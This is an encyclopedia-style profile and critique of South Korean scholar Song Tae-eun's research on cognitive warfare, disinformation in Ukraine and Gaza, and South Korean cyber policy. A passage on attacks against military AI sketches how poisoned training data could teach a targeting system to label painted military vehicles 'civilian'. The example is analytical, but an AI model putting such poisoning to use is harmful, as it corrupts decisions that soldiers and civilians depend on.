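# Song Tae-eun: South Korean scholar of information warfare and technology security

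## Education, post at the diplomatic academy and public roles

Song Tae-eun (송태은), who also publishes as Tae-Eun Song, is a South Korean scholar of international relations. She studies how states attack one another through computer networks and by influencing what people believe, and she writes about artificial intelligence as both a tool and a target in these conflicts. She is an assistant professor at the Korea National Diplomatic Academy (KNDA) in Seoul, the foreign ministry's institute for diplomatic training and policy research.

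### Education and employer

Song has a master's degree from the University of California, San Diego, and a doctorate in international relations from Seoul National University, according to *Tae-Eun Song*, a short online profile from the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy (CSDS) at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The profile does not give her thesis title, her earlier posts or the year she joined KNDA. She held her present rank by September 2024, when the magazine of South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute published her essay *현대 전쟁의 사이버 인지전과 뇌과학의 무기화* (2024) ("Cyber cognitive warfare in modern war and the weaponisation of brain science"). The byline placed her in KNDA's Department of International Security and Unification Studies. The Brussels profile still listed the same rank and department in January 2026.

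Besides training diplomats, KNDA houses the Institute of Foreign Affairs and National Security (IFANS), which publishes Song's policy reports. The institute has long been tied to the foreign ministry. CSDS's *Sung-han Kim*, a profile of another scholar, lists Kim as a professor at IFANS from 1994 to 2007 and places the institute under what was then the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. Kim later became vice foreign minister and, in 2022, national security adviser. His career is only one example, but it suggests how closely the institute and the government can be connected.

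Song's essay lists a foreign ministry email address under her name. This affiliation is relevant to her policy advice because she urges the government to build up its defences against disinformation, and the foreign ministry would be one of the ministries involved in that work.

Kim Heung-kyu, the academy's head, discussed the North Korean leader's visit to China in *김흥규 국립외교원장 “北, 러와 동맹으로 안보 확보… 中과 협력해 경제문제 풀기”* (Kang, 2026), an interview that the newspaper Segye Ilbo ran on 1 December. In his view, Beijing wants more influence over Pyongyang and a counterweight to its closeness with Russia.

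In July 2026 the foreign ministry disclosed that an unknown attacker had taken over the server of KNDA's online training system in April or May 2025. The system held about 10,000 records. Kang (2026) reported in the Electronic Times, a technology newspaper, that the leak probably covered the personal details of practically every South Korean diplomat (*한국 외교관 전원 '최대 1만건' 신상 털렸다…"北·中 해킹조직 공격 가능성 배제 안해"*). A ministry official called the breach unprecedented and a matter of national security. The attacker was after data, whereas Song mainly studies attacks on judgement.

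### What she studies

In her 2024 essay, Song defines *cognitive warfare* as a form of war that attacks how an enemy's individuals, public and commanders perceive and think, so that they make decisions that suit the attacker. According to Song, an attacker can try to disrupt the enemy's decision-making by setting it against its allies, drawing its attention away from the real objective with genuine or invented threats, or sending out so much information that it no longer picks out what matters.

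Much of this resembles the propaganda and psychological operations of the Cold War, and Song acknowledges that psychological warfare and cognitive warfare are practically the same concept. She attributes the rise of the newer term to changed circumstances. Social media carry messages across borders instantly and to a far larger audience, so a state can try to influence public opinion in another country all the time. AI algorithms make it easy to produce such messages and deliver them in bulk. These changes are good reasons to expect more of the activity, but weaker reasons to give it a new name. The name is more useful later in the essay, where she stretches it to cover attacks on the brain itself and on military AI.

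Song uses *influence operation* to mean cognitive warfare in peacetime, a campaign to unsettle opinion in another country and so improve one's own diplomatic or military position. She writes that governments in effect treat the organised, state-backed spreading of falsehoods by algorithm as a cyberattack, and that Western countries see it as a challenge to their sovereignty. Shin (2024) gives a South Korean example in *한국의 디지털 민주주의 수호를 위한 제언*, a brief on defending digital democracy for the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Seoul. The brief cites a November 2023 report in which the country's National Cyber Security Center described Chinese influence activity through websites posing as news outlets.

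Song's definition covers operations against *another* country's public opinion, so it excludes what a government does to its own public. Shin also mentions the 2013 affair over online opinion, which involved South Korea's National Intelligence Service and the armed forces' Cyber Command. A domestic case of that kind can involve much the same methods as a foreign one, but it would need a different label in Song's scheme.

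*Disinformation* is false information that someone spreads on purpose. *Misinformation* is also false, but the person who passes it on may well believe it. Song's essay uses a separate Korean term for each. 허위정보 means "false information", and 허위조작정보 adds a word for fabrication or manipulation. The distinction is hard to apply because anyone who counts posts from outside has to infer the intention from the text. The same false post can be disinformation when the operator of a bot account (a social media account run by software) sends it out, and misinformation an hour later when a sincere reader shares it.

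A *hybrid threat* combines military and non-military means, often short of open war. A state might break into the computers of a power company, spread rumours about the blackout that follows and hold a military exercise near the border in the same week. Each step alone may look too small to justify an armed response. In a 2021 article with the term in its title, Song treats online psychological warfare as one instrument of such a threat.

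### Where she publishes

The National Assembly Library (국회도서관) catalogue has the full record of Song's 2022 article on the war in Ukraine, including its bibliography, which begins with her 2021 piece. Her 2024 essay cites two of her IFANS reports. A third appears in *기타자료* ("Other materials"), a reading list on the website of IETS, an institute at Korea University. The date of her book comes from the bookshop Librairie Coréenne's listing for *Cognitive warfare, psychological warfare tactics that hack the brain*. The following list draws on these sources, with titles translated into English where the records have only Korean.

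| Year | Title | Where it appeared | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Goals and tactics of cyber psychological warfare as a means of hybrid threat in the digital age | 세계지역연구논총, vol. 39, no. 1 | Journal article |
| 2022 | Information and psychological warfare of 2022 Russia-Ukraine War | 국제정치논총, vol. 62, pp. 213–255 | Journal article |
| 2023 | Cyber influence operations using disinformation and national security | IFANS, Policy Research Series (정책연구시리즈), no. 2023-13 | Policy report |
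| 2024 | Cyber cognitive warfare in the Israel–Hamas war | IFANS, Analysis of Major International Issues (주요국제문제분석), no. 2024-11 | Policy report |
| 2024 | Cyber cognitive warfare in modern war and the weaponisation of brain science | Magazine of the Software Policy & Research Institute, vol. 123 | Essay |
| By February 2025 | Recent cyber threats and South Korea's Indo-Pacific cyber security diplomacy | IFANS | Policy report |
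| 2025 | Cognitive Warfare: Psychological Tactics of Brain-Hacking | Book, 296 pages | Popular book |

The last column helps readers judge how far to rely on a text. Before a refereed journal publishes an article, its editors send the manuscript to outside specialists, usually without the author's name, who can demand changes or advise rejection. This often takes months. A policy institute publishes its own reports without needing approval from outside referees. It writes for officials who want an answer while the question is still open, and it normally expects the author to end with recommendations. Policy reports are therefore quicker and more practical, but they leave more of the checking to the reader.

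Referees can judge whether an article's argument follows from its sources, but they do not gather the evidence again. This limit applies to Song's 2022 article, which appeared in 국제정치논총, the journal of the Korean Association of International Studies, in an issue where three of the eight articles dealt with the Russian invasion. The library's record lists 76 references, all but two of them in English. Many are news reports, and most of the rest are government papers, think-tank studies and company statements. Five come from Russia Today, the Russian state broadcaster, presumably as examples of Moscow's messaging. Song last consulted any of these sources in August 2022, less than six months into the war.

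The 2024 essay is one of her lighter works, at six pages with a bibliography of three entries, all by Song herself. She takes figures on social media posts about Gaza from *The Economist* and Cyabra, an Israeli security company, but gives no reference for either.

The undated row in the table is an IFANS report that IETS posted on 17 February 2025, though the report may well be older. IETS put it next to two papers from Washington think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Center for a New American Security.

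Song's book came out on 2 June 2025, according to Librairie Coréenne. The shop's listing names neither author nor publisher, but the title and subject match those of the book in her Brussels profile. The book is for a general audience. The first chapter covers anger and fear, the second covers topics such as dopamine, dating tactics and whether to keep a New Year's resolution secret, and the third covers mind-reading and brain control. Disinformation and the stories that states tell about their wars don't appear until the fourth chapter, and bots and algorithms until the fifth. The publisher recommends the book as a "survival guide" for ordinary people dealing with vast amounts of information. The article and the reports are better sources for the evidence behind Song's claims about Ukraine or Gaza.

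### Advisory and association roles

Song also sits on the advisory committee of the Cyber Operations Command, the military's cyber unit and the successor to the Cyber Command of 2013. She has received commendations from the Army Training & Doctrine Command and Army Headquarters, though CSDS, which lists them, gives no dates or reasons. The commendations are good evidence that the army has found her useful, but little evidence that her account of cognitive warfare is right, since a command can value a lecturer or adviser for many reasons.

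She is also research director of two academic study committees, one on emerging technologies and cybersecurity at the Korean Association of International Studies and one on cybersecurity diplomacy at the Korean Association of Cybersecurity Studies. The Korean Association of International Studies also publishes the journal that carried her Ukraine article. Her profile listed all of these roles in January 2026. The two directorships are the most likely to be out of date now, because committee posts in scholarly associations tend to change hands often.

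On 10 April 2025, Song lectured to students at Chung-Ang University in Seoul on cyber and cognitive warfare, opening a series run by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation for Freedom (FNF), a German political foundation, and a Korean partner, Hanmiyeon. Lin Choi, an officer in FNF's Korea office, writes in the foundation's *Cyber and Cognitive Warfare in the Digital Age* (2025) that students asked her about the tension between digital sovereignty and international cooperation, and about the vulnerabilities of private companies and their suppliers. Several students returned to phishing, which remains one of the most common forms of cyberattack.

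## Her studies of cognitive warfare in Ukraine and Gaza, and of attacks on the brain and on military AI

### Psychological warfare under a newer name

In 2022 Song described the struggle for opinion over Ukraine as "information and psychological warfare", a phrase that appears in her article's title as recorded by the National Assembly Library. By 2024 she was writing about "cognitive warfare" in both Ukraine and Gaza. Her label had changed more than her subject, since she treats the two concepts as practically the same in her 2024 essay.

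The term "cognitive warfare" predates the social media and AI algorithms to which Song attributes its rise. In *결심체계를 뒤흔드는 인지전* ("Cognitive warfare that shakes the decision-making system", 2025), Yang Uk, a specialist in military strategy at the Asan Institute, credits the first use to Arden Dahl, who wrote at the US Air University in 1996 and used the term for a way of making an opponent's decisions slower or less accurate. Yang writes that it attracted little attention until the late 2010s, when Russian and Chinese manipulation of opinion and elections revived it. Politics, as well as technology, may therefore explain its spread. Song also gives a political cause for NATO's interest in cognitive warfare, which she traces to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014.

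Yang also disagrees with her about the concept, arguing that psychological warfare works mainly on emotion, and cognitive warfare on perception and thinking. One of his examples is an attacker who sets off false alarms until the defenders ignore the alarm or turn it off. This differs from dropping leaflets on demoralised troops, because the attacker has not frightened anyone or won anyone over to a cause. But Yang blurs the distinction when he lists propaganda among the three main methods of cognitive warfare and describes it as stirring up emotion to disturb cognition. Song's definition already includes flooding an enemy with information.

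Writers close to NATO distinguish cognitive warfare from psychological operations more sharply. NATO's *Cognitive Warfare* (2025), a report from the alliance's Chief Scientist, describes psychological operations as planned communication aimed at approved audiences. Cognitive warfare, according to the report, can use any means, need not have a specific audience, and may begin without the attacker knowing what change in behaviour will follow. James Giordano (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, recalls that NATO's early studies, on which he worked, already rejected the idea that cognitive warfare was merely "PSYOPS with better tools".

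Tanna Krewson, the architect of NATO's concept, and Peter Clarke, a former NATO communications planner, go further in *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). They would count the bombing of a bridge as part of cognitive warfare if the attacker chose the bridge mainly for what its loss would mean to the population, but not if the aim was to cut a supply route. To apply this test, an outsider has to know what the attacker intended.

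Song's view holds up well for most of what she counts, namely posts, hashtags and followers. Messages meant to lower an enemy's morale or win over foreign opinion have long been called psychological warfare. Her view fits less well with the cyberattack that opened the war in Ukraine.

### Ukraine

About an hour before the 2022 invasion, Russia used malware to attack Viasat, an American satellite company whose service Ukraine's armed forces were using for command and control. Song calls this the largest wartime cyberattack ever. She discusses it under *information operations*, the effort to know more than the enemy about the battlefield, which she regards as the most important part of cognitive warfare. The attack interfered with how commanders received reports and gave orders, but it did not persuade anyone of anything, so it is closer to what Dahl had in mind in 1996 than to psychological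 warfare.

Song puts Ukraine ahead in the contest over opinion and attributes its lead to Western help. Western governments disclosed sensitive information about the battlefield and the Russian military early, which made Ukraine's account of events more convincing. Western companies also own most of the platforms on which people followed the war. Meta and Google closed the pages of the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik and TASS and blocked updates to their apps, so Moscow had trouble spreading its account. The essay's short passage on Ukraine touches on all three contests listed in the subtitle of her 2022 article, which are over narratives, digital platforms and "convening power", or the ability to gather supporters.

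Other analysts support parts of this. Yang writes that the United States disrupted Russia's cognitive warfare by announcing beforehand that it would invade in February. *Beyond Bullets and Bombs*, an analysis of both wars by the Washington think tank CSIS, also argues that success in the information contest depends partly on what large technology companies allow or remove.

However, Song gives no audience figures for Ukraine, and she bases her statement that the bans worked on the fact that the companies imposed them. Neither Meta nor Google runs Telegram, the most influential social network in the area, so their bans could not close that channel. According to Yang, Russian media falsely reported in late February 2022 that Russia had won control of the air, and the story spread through Ukraine's forces on Telegram, causing temporary confusion.

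Some Russian messages also failed for reasons largely unrelated to platforms. Yang describes a campaign that portrayed President Zelensky as a Nazi about to massacre the Russian minority. When Russian troops entered southern Ukraine, where many ethnic Russians live, hardly anyone came out to welcome them. People there could compare the claim with what they saw around them, so it might have failed even if they had all been able to watch RT.

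The disclosures also had limits. Krewson and Clarke say the disclosures stripped Russia of deniability but did not stop its invasion. Although they want NATO to do more of this work, they concede that the evidence for influence operations of every kind is thin, and that the results look modest as mass persuasion. Song's claim that Ukraine had better channels and better information is fairly safe, but the thin evidence makes it harder to say how many minds this changed.

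### Gaza

The opposite happened in Gaza, Song's second case. Israel began with an organised campaign and paid platforms to carry advertisements about its dead, aimed mainly at Europe. Within weeks, she writes, messages supporting Hamas overwhelmed Israel's in volume and speed. She sees this as a major reason why Israel, the first victim in the war, came under such harsh international criticism, though she also mentions the civilians killed in Israeli air strikes on refugee camps.

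Her case rests on these figures, all from October 2023:

| Figure | Period | Source she names |
|---|---|---|
| Four pro-Palestinian posts for each pro-Israeli one on Instagram, X and YouTube | 7–23 October | *The Economist* |
| 312,000 pro-Hamas posts | First two days | Cyabra |
| 616 posts from a single account | First two days | None directly; given as an example after Cyabra's count |
| 530 million viewers for fake and bot accounts backing Hamas | First two days | None directly; same passage |
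| One pro-Hamas account in four a bot, about 40,000 bots in all | October | None |
| Four times as many followers for #standwithPalestine as for #standwithIsrael | 23–30 October | None |
| 210,000 pro-Palestinian posts against 17,000 pro-Israeli | 23–30 October | None |

Song writes that the 312,000 posts her source reported over two days amount to a new post every few minutes, but the correct rate is about 108 a minute. She probably confused the total with the single account's 616 posts, which average one every 4 minutes and 40 seconds.

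It is hard to tell from the total who was posting. About 500 accounts posting as often as that one account could have produced all 312,000 posts, and so could 156,000 people who each posted twice. If 40,000 bots made up a quarter of the pro-Hamas accounts, there were about 160,000 accounts, averaging roughly two posts each. This is only a rough check, because the counts may not cover the same days. By Song's own figure, three-quarters of the accounts were not bots, yet she concludes that it is no exaggeration to say that bots lead cognitive warfare on social media. That might be true if each bot posted far more than each person did, but she gives no figure for the bots' share of the posts.

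The figures also count different things. Cyabra counted posts in favour of Hamas, while *The Economist* counted posts in favour of the Palestinians, yet Song uses both as evidence of how well Hamas was doing. Someone who detests Hamas may still share a photograph of a bombed street in Gaza out of pity for the people living there, and *The Economist* would count that post. Cyabra's count has a different weakness, because Cyabra is an Israeli company and was measuring support for Israel's enemy in the first days of a war. Its figure may well be right, but to judge it readers would need to know how Cyabra decided that a post was pro-Hamas or that an account was fake, and Song does not explain this.

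She infers from the speed and scale of the posting that Hamas had carefully prepared its online bases and its use of algorithms before the war. The best evidence for this comes from the first two days. An account that posts every few minutes, day and night, is probably automated or run by several people. Song adds that fake accounts backing Hamas put pro-Israeli hashtags on their posts so that more people would see them, which looks deliberate. Both observations suggest that someone organised the posting, but they don't show that it was Hamas, and Song herself raises the possibility that Iran or other supporters in the region joined in. She also describes accounts on X that presented themselves as open-source intelligence and spread falsehoods about the war, perhaps for money.

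The later figures fit her inference poorly. The two rival hashtags had similar followings from 16 to 23 October, and the gap opened only the following week, more than two weeks into the war. Preparation should have given Hamas its biggest advantage at the start. If many ordinary users were reacting to the news, one would expect the gap to grow as the bombing continued.

Even the timing of the bot accounts is unclear. In November 2023 *SNS*, an editorial column in the Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, also put their number at over 40,000 but described them as created since the war broke out. If these are the same accounts, they are poor evidence of preparation before the war. The accounts' creation dates would help settle the matter, as would signs that many of them posted the same text at the same time.

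Google's *Tool of first Resort-Report* (2024) found no rise in cyber operations against Israeli targets before the Hamas attack, and no sign that Hamas had integrated such operations into its fighting. It contrasted this with Ukraine, where Moscow kept combining cyberattacks with military action. The finding does not refute Song's claim, since a group could prepare to post online without preparing to hack. But it does not support her claim either, although cyber operations are where one might first look for signs of digital preparation.

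Yang reaches almost the opposite verdict on Israel, which he considers outstanding at cognitive warfare. He describes how in 2021 the Israeli military announced on social media that it was entering Gaza, drew Hamas fighters out of their tunnels and then struck them from the air. His other main example is the explosion at al-Ahli hospital on 17 October 2023. Hamas blamed Israel, and Israel quickly released an analysis of the strike and what it presented as an intercepted Hamas conversation. Yang writes that later investigation traced the blast to a Hamas rocket. His claim is firmer than the Human Rights Watch report he cites, whose title refers to evidence of a misfired rocket and calls for a full investigation. He also notes that Earshot, an audio analysis group, judged the recording to be manipulated, but he thinks even a forgery would show how well prepared Israel was.

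Yang and Song can both be right, because Yang is judging speed and military usefulness while Song is judging volume and world opinion. A government can deceive a few hundred fighters in an afternoon and still fail to win over world opinion in the following month. Neither author measures what readers believed before and after seeing the posts.

### From messages to the brain

The last part of Song's argument concerns the future. If the aim of cognitive warfare is to wreck the decisions of leaders and commanders, she reasons, then its real target is the brain, and an attacker who could reach the brain directly would no longer bother with false news. Her forecast runs as follows:

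1. Researchers observe which parts of the brain become active, and how brainwaves change, when a person is sad, happy, angry or in love.
2. They convert the brainwaves that accompany a particular thought or action into electrical signals, and AI analyses the signals.
3. An attacker uses the results to direct brainwaves at a person or group, changing their mood or setting off a particular action.

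Song reports that science can already observe brain activity. She treats attacks on the brain as a prediction, though not consistently. She explains why such attacks "have become reality", but later says only that they could become possible. The essay gives no example of one.

Song's argument is weakest where it moves from recording brain activity to inducing it. Measuring brainwaves normally requires electrodes on or in the head of a cooperative person. Knowing what anger looks like on a recording does not enable an attacker to produce it in a general who is a hundred kilometres away and wearing no electrodes. The attacker would need some way to deliver the signal, and Song names no device or experiment that comes close. Her discussion of brain–machine interfaces, which translate brain activity into commands for a machine, is more plausible because the user wants the connection to work.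 She expects this research to lead to weapons that soldiers steer by thought, and to soldiers with enhanced abilities.

NATO's scientists are more cautious than Song about attacks on the brain. They write in the Chief Scientist's report that advances in neurobiology, AI and biotechnology increase the potential for cognitive attacks, and they list cognitive neuroscience among seven fields in which the alliance needs more knowledge. They expect technologies that can affect cognition to develop over the coming decades. The report supports Song's view of where the technology is heading, but it does not show that anyone has a weapon that can attack the brain.

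Krewson (2025), in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept*, imagines a less exotic route. An attacker obtains someone's smartwatch data, sees from their heart rate and sleep that they are tired or upset, and sends them an inflammatory message at that moment. Krewson presents this as a future scenario that could arrive very soon. It needs no new physics, because the message still reaches the brain through the eyes and the body data only help the sender choose the time. If attacks that exploit body measurements become common, they seem much more likely to take this form.

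### From the brain to military AI

Song gives two reasons why AI will also become a target. First, commanders increasingly work with AI systems that give them knowledge and advice, or even decide for them, so an enemy can try to spoil a decision by attacking the system. Second, developers use brain research to make algorithms more like the brain, so Song expects attacks on brains to lead to attacks on AI training data.

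The argument from reliance on AI is sufficient without the one from brain research. If an army trains a system to identify enemy vehicles in aerial photographs, an attacker with access to the training data could add thousands of pictures in which vehicles with a certain paint pattern are labeled "civilian". The system would learn this false rule, and the attacker would then paint the pattern on real military vehicles. An officer using the system would make a bad decision even though nobody had tried to change the officer's beliefs. The attacker would need access to the data and some knowledge of machine learning, but no knowledge of neuroscience.

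This half of the forecast has better support. The NATO Chief Scientist's report lists "artificial cognition" among the possible targets of cognitive warfare, and Krewson defines such warfare as the deliberate targeting of human and machine cognition. Yang, drawing partly on a 2018 article in the Chinese military's newspaper, reports that China wants to analyse an enemy's algorithms to induce errors or bias in them. These sources show that military thinkers on several sides have the idea of corrupting an opposing army's AI. They are weaker evidence that anyone has done so in war, and Song does not claim that anyone has.

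She extends the category further, to wearable equipment such as night-vision devices, powered exoskeletons and GPS units that contain AI. Causing these to malfunction could, in her view, count as a cognitive attack. Few people would call jamming a soldier's GPS psychological warfare, so her inclusion of attacks on algorithms is hard to reconcile with her claim that cognitive and psychological warfare are practically the same. She may mean that the two were once nearly identical and that cognitive warfare has since broadened.

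A broad definition also creates practical problems. Krewson and Clarke recommend that NATO give operations against machines to its cyber staff, and operations that use the same networks to reach people to its information staff. The two jobs require different skills, and someone who can find tampered training data won't necessarily know why a rumour spreads in one town but not in the next.

### NATO's concept

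According to Song, NATO has done more than any other organisation to develop cognitive warfare as a military subject, with brain scientists, computer engineers and fighter pilots all contributing to the discussion. In September 2024 she expected NATO's Military Committee to approve the final version of a cognitive warfare concept before the end of the year. Her expectation was reasonable. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which prepares the alliance for future wars, had planned to deliver the final version by summer 2024 but was still working on it that July, according to its announcement *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024).

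NATO approved the concept, but apparently later than Song expected. In September 2026 Krewson and Clarke called it "recently approved" and cited it as a 2025 document, without giving the exact date or saying which body approved it. NATO's doctrine on psychological operations now refers to the concept by name.

Song writes that NATO research in 2016 and 2017 led to the view that the human mind would become a sixth area of operations, alongside land, sea, air, cyberspace and space. The Chief Scientist's report, however, traces a proposal for a "human domain" to Allied Command Transformation's Innovation Hub, which began exploring the subject in 2020, and states that NATO does not recognise cognition as a separate domain. NATO instead treats it as a dimension that cuts across the existing five. China, by contrast, officially counts cognition as a domain of war, according to Yang.

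## Her advice on South Korea's cyber defence and foreign disinformation

### Treating disinformation as an attack

Song expects attacks on the brain one day, but she advises South Korea to deal with false posts first. In her 2024 essay she classes state-backed disinformation with cyberattacks, or even "cyber terror". She fears it will make people stop trusting their government and help subversive movements grow from below, and that the state may eventually be unable to function. She therefore says the armed forces and intelligence services should deal with the threat together, even in peacetime. She presents part of this argument as the Western view, but she bases her recommendations to Seoul on it. She had already covered the subject in her 2023 IFANS report on influence operations, subtitled "Current state and countermeasures".

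The comparison with a cyberattack is the weakest step in the argument. A hacker enters a computer system without permission, but someone who posts a lie on a social network is using it much as any other customer does. The European Union calls such campaigns "foreign information manipulation and interference", and Shin points out in her Asan Institute brief on digital democracy that the term covers mostly legal behaviour. Calling a campaign an attack implies that soldiers and intelligence officers should respond, but diplomats or a civilian regulator could handle much of a campaign that consists of lawful posts with a hidden sponsor. The EU gives the job to its diplomatic service.

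Song's inclusion of the intelligence services is fairly ordinary. Shin compared the arrangements in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU, and found that only Britain and the EU keep the work outside the departments that house intelligence agencies. None of the five gives the lead to the armed forces.

Song's essay ends with these recommendations:

- The government should first improve its monitoring of South Korean cyberspace, so that it notices a campaign early.
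- Ministries and private organisations should write scenarios for cognitive warfare and rehearse them as national crises.
- Officials should predict the false stories that an enemy might spread, on subjects from defence to the environment, and keep a manual of responses.
- The government should build a strategic communication system and an information-sharing platform that connect all ministries.
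- Companies should help with the monitoring, and the government should inform civil society quickly and raise public awareness of security.
- South Korea should share more intelligence with its allies, and work with partners in the Indo-Pacific on strategic communication and brain research.

The manual is probably the most practical of these. Suppose a rumour spreads that North Korean agents have poisoned a reservoir. A ministry that has rehearsed the case knows which laboratory will test the water and who will announce the result, so it may answer within hours. The manual is less useful against stories that nobody predicted or that officials can't yet disprove. Monitoring is the most contentious item on the list because of what happened in 2013.

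### The 2013 affair and free expression

In the 2013 affair, South Korea's National Intelligence Service and the military's Cyber Command had manipulated online opinion at home. Supreme Court rulings in 2018 and 2020 left those involved with criminal convictions. Song now wants the military and intelligence services to work together against foreign manipulation, and she advises Cyber Command's successor.

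Shin takes the objection seriously but does not oppose the work. She thinks the affair made foreign influence a taboo subject and left South Korea behind other democracies, and that further delay would be a dereliction of duty. She also warns that a government can damage democracy in the name of protecting it, and that an agency looking for foreign influence in everyday online conversation can easily intrude on private life.

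Song does not answer this objection in her essay, where she never discusses free expression or oversight by courts and parliament. A monitor has to read a post before deciding who is behind it, so defining influence operations as foreign, as Song does, would not exempt what South Koreans say to each other from monitoring. In *이재명 정부의 사이버 안보 법·전략에 대한 제언*, a brief on cybersecurity law and strategy for the new government of Lee Jae-myung, Shin (2025) writes that telling one citizen's misbehaviour from an organised foreign campaign can itself look like censorship or surveillance.

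In 2024 she proposed a separate agency, with analysts from several ministries, that would publish its findings. The National Intelligence Service is the country's only intelligence agency of its kind and has to work in secret, so it is a poor choice for a job that depends on public trust. Shin also proposed that parliament define the agency's task in law and set up a body to supervise it. In France, an ethics committee oversees the unit that deals with foreign digital interference. The British unit analyses anonymised public data, does not monitor political debate, and never refers posts by journalists, politicians or parties to the platforms.

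A new agency would have to build skills that the intelligence service already has. In 2023, the service's National Cyber Security Center worked with South Korean companies to expose the Chinese websites posing as news outlets, and Shin calls this a model of cooperation. Still, Shin's safeguards would fit Song's plan fairly easily. They would mainly affect the monitoring, since rehearsals, a manual and better communication between ministries require no surveillance.

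### Weak coordination and a missing law

In her April 2025 lecture, Song focused more on capacity. According to FNF, she argued that South Korea ranks high in digital infrastructure but lacks cybersecurity resources, organisational capacity and coordination between sectors. A comparison of seven countries' national cybersecurity strategies by Harvard's Belfer Center supports her argument. Shin (2025) reports that the centre ranked South Korea's 2024 strategy last, largely because it lacked detail, although it had rated the country's technical capabilities relatively well.

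The law is fragmented too. In *International Cyber Operations*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, So Jeong Kim (2026) writes that public bodies, private companies and the military each manage cybersecurity under their own laws and regulations. Legislators have tried since 2006 to pass a basic law covering all of them. Three bills lapsed when the last parliament's term ended in 2024, and a member of the People Power Party introduced another in July 2025. Kim blames the failures on public distrust of the National Intelligence Service and fear of domestic surveillance. Shin adds that ministries have fought over which should be in charge.

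Without a basic law, the government has extended the intelligence service's powers by presidential decree. Since March 2024 the service's director has been able to track and disable hackers' bases abroad and in North Korea before they attack. The service can also take countermeasures against South Koreans with links to foreign actors. Shin objects that the decree requires no approval from a court or the president, although an earlier bill with similar powers would have required the president's consent. She wants the powers and their limits written into the law that governs the intelligence service. She also wants a separate law on foreign interference, because she found no existing statute that covers it adequately. She thinks the argument over a single basic law has wasted 20 years.

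Song (2025) confirmed in a 13 November policy brief for CSDS in Brussels that South Korea still had no comprehensive cybersecurity law. This is the most recent clear statement, since Kim's 2026 paper describes the situation in July 2025. It is uncertain whether parliament has passed a law since November. Song regards the lack of a law as a constraint that "cannot justify a passive approach". That is reasonable for joint exercises with Europe, which can go ahead without a new law, but less so for domestic monitoring, where a law would define what officials may read and protect those who stay within its limits.

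The government has adopted something close to her general approach to disinformation. Kim reports that the National Cybersecurity Basic Plan, which the president's office summarised on 1 September 2024, includes laying a foundation for responding to disinformation that divides public opinion. The plan lists this under "offensive cyber defense", so it too treats disinformation as a matter for cyber defence. Song's essay appeared the same month, too late to have influenced the plan. Her 2023 report could have influenced it, but there is no evidence that it did.

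### Geopolitics and AI

Song's Brussels brief is about cooperation between South Korea and Europe. She had already written about cyber diplomacy in her IFANS report on the Indo-Pacific. In the brief, she accepts that AI has made attacks more advanced but thinks geopolitics is the more fundamental cause of their increase. She points to the rivalry between the United States and China, the war in Ukraine, and the wars involving Israel, Hamas and Iran.

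Politics affects the choice of targets. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2025), thinks Russia probably chooses which EU countries to target partly based on their support for Ukraine. But most attacks are not the work of states or their allies. ENISA's *Threat Landscape 2025* classed only 7.2% of incidents in the EU between July 2024 and July 2025 as state-aligned. Even among the EU's own institutions, which are obvious targets for spies, cybercrime made up 30% of recorded activity in 2025, compared with 38% for espionage and prepositioning (entering a system to prepare for a later attack), according to CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*.

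Song's explanation therefore fits the attacks that worry foreign ministries better than it fits the global rise in cyber threats, which she sets out to explain. She offers no way to measure the effects of politics and technology separately. If AI makes attacks cheaper, they can become more common even when relations between states stay the same.

### North Korea's targets

Most of the brief's evidence concerns North Korea, which Song believes has begun to target Europe. She also writes that South Korea's military recorded over 9,200 attempted intrusions in the first half of 2025, about 45% more than a year earlier, and that most of them probably came from North Korea.

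Song cites Microsoft's figures for the year to June 2023 to show that North Korea's targets have widened. The United States received 42% of North Korean attacks, Europe and Central Asia 18%, and South Korea 16%. She calls this a striking shift because South Korea had previously been the main target. However, she gives no earlier shares, and the figures were more than two years old when she published them. Microsoft can also count only the attacks it detects, so each region's share depends partly on how many customers Microsoft has there.

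The evidence on North Korean IT workers is better. These workers pose as freelancers from other countries and take remote jobs, and their pay helps fund the regime's weapons programmes. Song cites a Google report that American indictments and stricter employment checks have pushed them towards Europe, including Germany, Britain and Portugal. ENISA describes the same shift, which it dates to late 2024 or earlier. Some workers also collected sensitive data, and some reportedly extorted money from their employers when their contracts ended. CSIS's *Hidden Enablers* cites a UN estimate that such work earns North Korea up to $600 million a year worldwide.

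ENISA also mentions that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, targeted an EU defence company based in South Korea. Song does not use this case, but it suits her argument well because such an attack concerns authorities in both South Korea and the EU, and each may hold information that the other needs.

Song makes two serious errors with her figures. The first is to present ENISA's percentages (47% for Russia, 43% for China and 36% for North Korea) as a ranking of activity. They add up to 126%, so they can't be shares of the same total. In ENISA's report, they refer to activity that analysts could not match to a known hacking group. The report's wording is loose, but the percentages most likely give the proportion of each country's groups that remain unidentified. A high figure would then mean that analysts know less about who carries out a country's operations, not that the country carries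 out more of them.

Her ranking is nevertheless correct for EU member states, because ENISA separately lists Russia-linked groups as the most active, followed by groups linked to China and North Korea. For the EU's own institutions, CERT-EU ranks China first and Russia a close second.

The second error is more damaging. Song writes that North Korean hackers stole more than US$2.17 billion in cryptocurrency from European companies in early 2025. The *2025 Crypto Crime Mid-Year Update* (2025) by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, gives that figure as the total that all thieves stole from cryptocurrency services worldwide. North Korea stole $1.5 billion of it from a single exchange, Bybit, which is a Dubai company (Fortune, 2026). That leaves about $670 million for all other thefts from such services worldwide.

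Fortune also reports an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that groups linked to North Korea stole $2.02 billion in all of 2025. Song's figure is higher, though it covers only Europe in the first part of the year. She adds that Germany was among the top targets. Germany is near the top of a list in the Chainalysis update, but the list counts people who lost money from their personal wallets, and Chainalysis does not blame North Korea for those thefts.

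Even correct totals would be weak evidence of a move towards Europe, because one large theft can make any region look like the new main target. Fortune (2025), citing Chainalysis, reports that three hacks accounted for more than two thirds of the cryptocurrency stolen that year.

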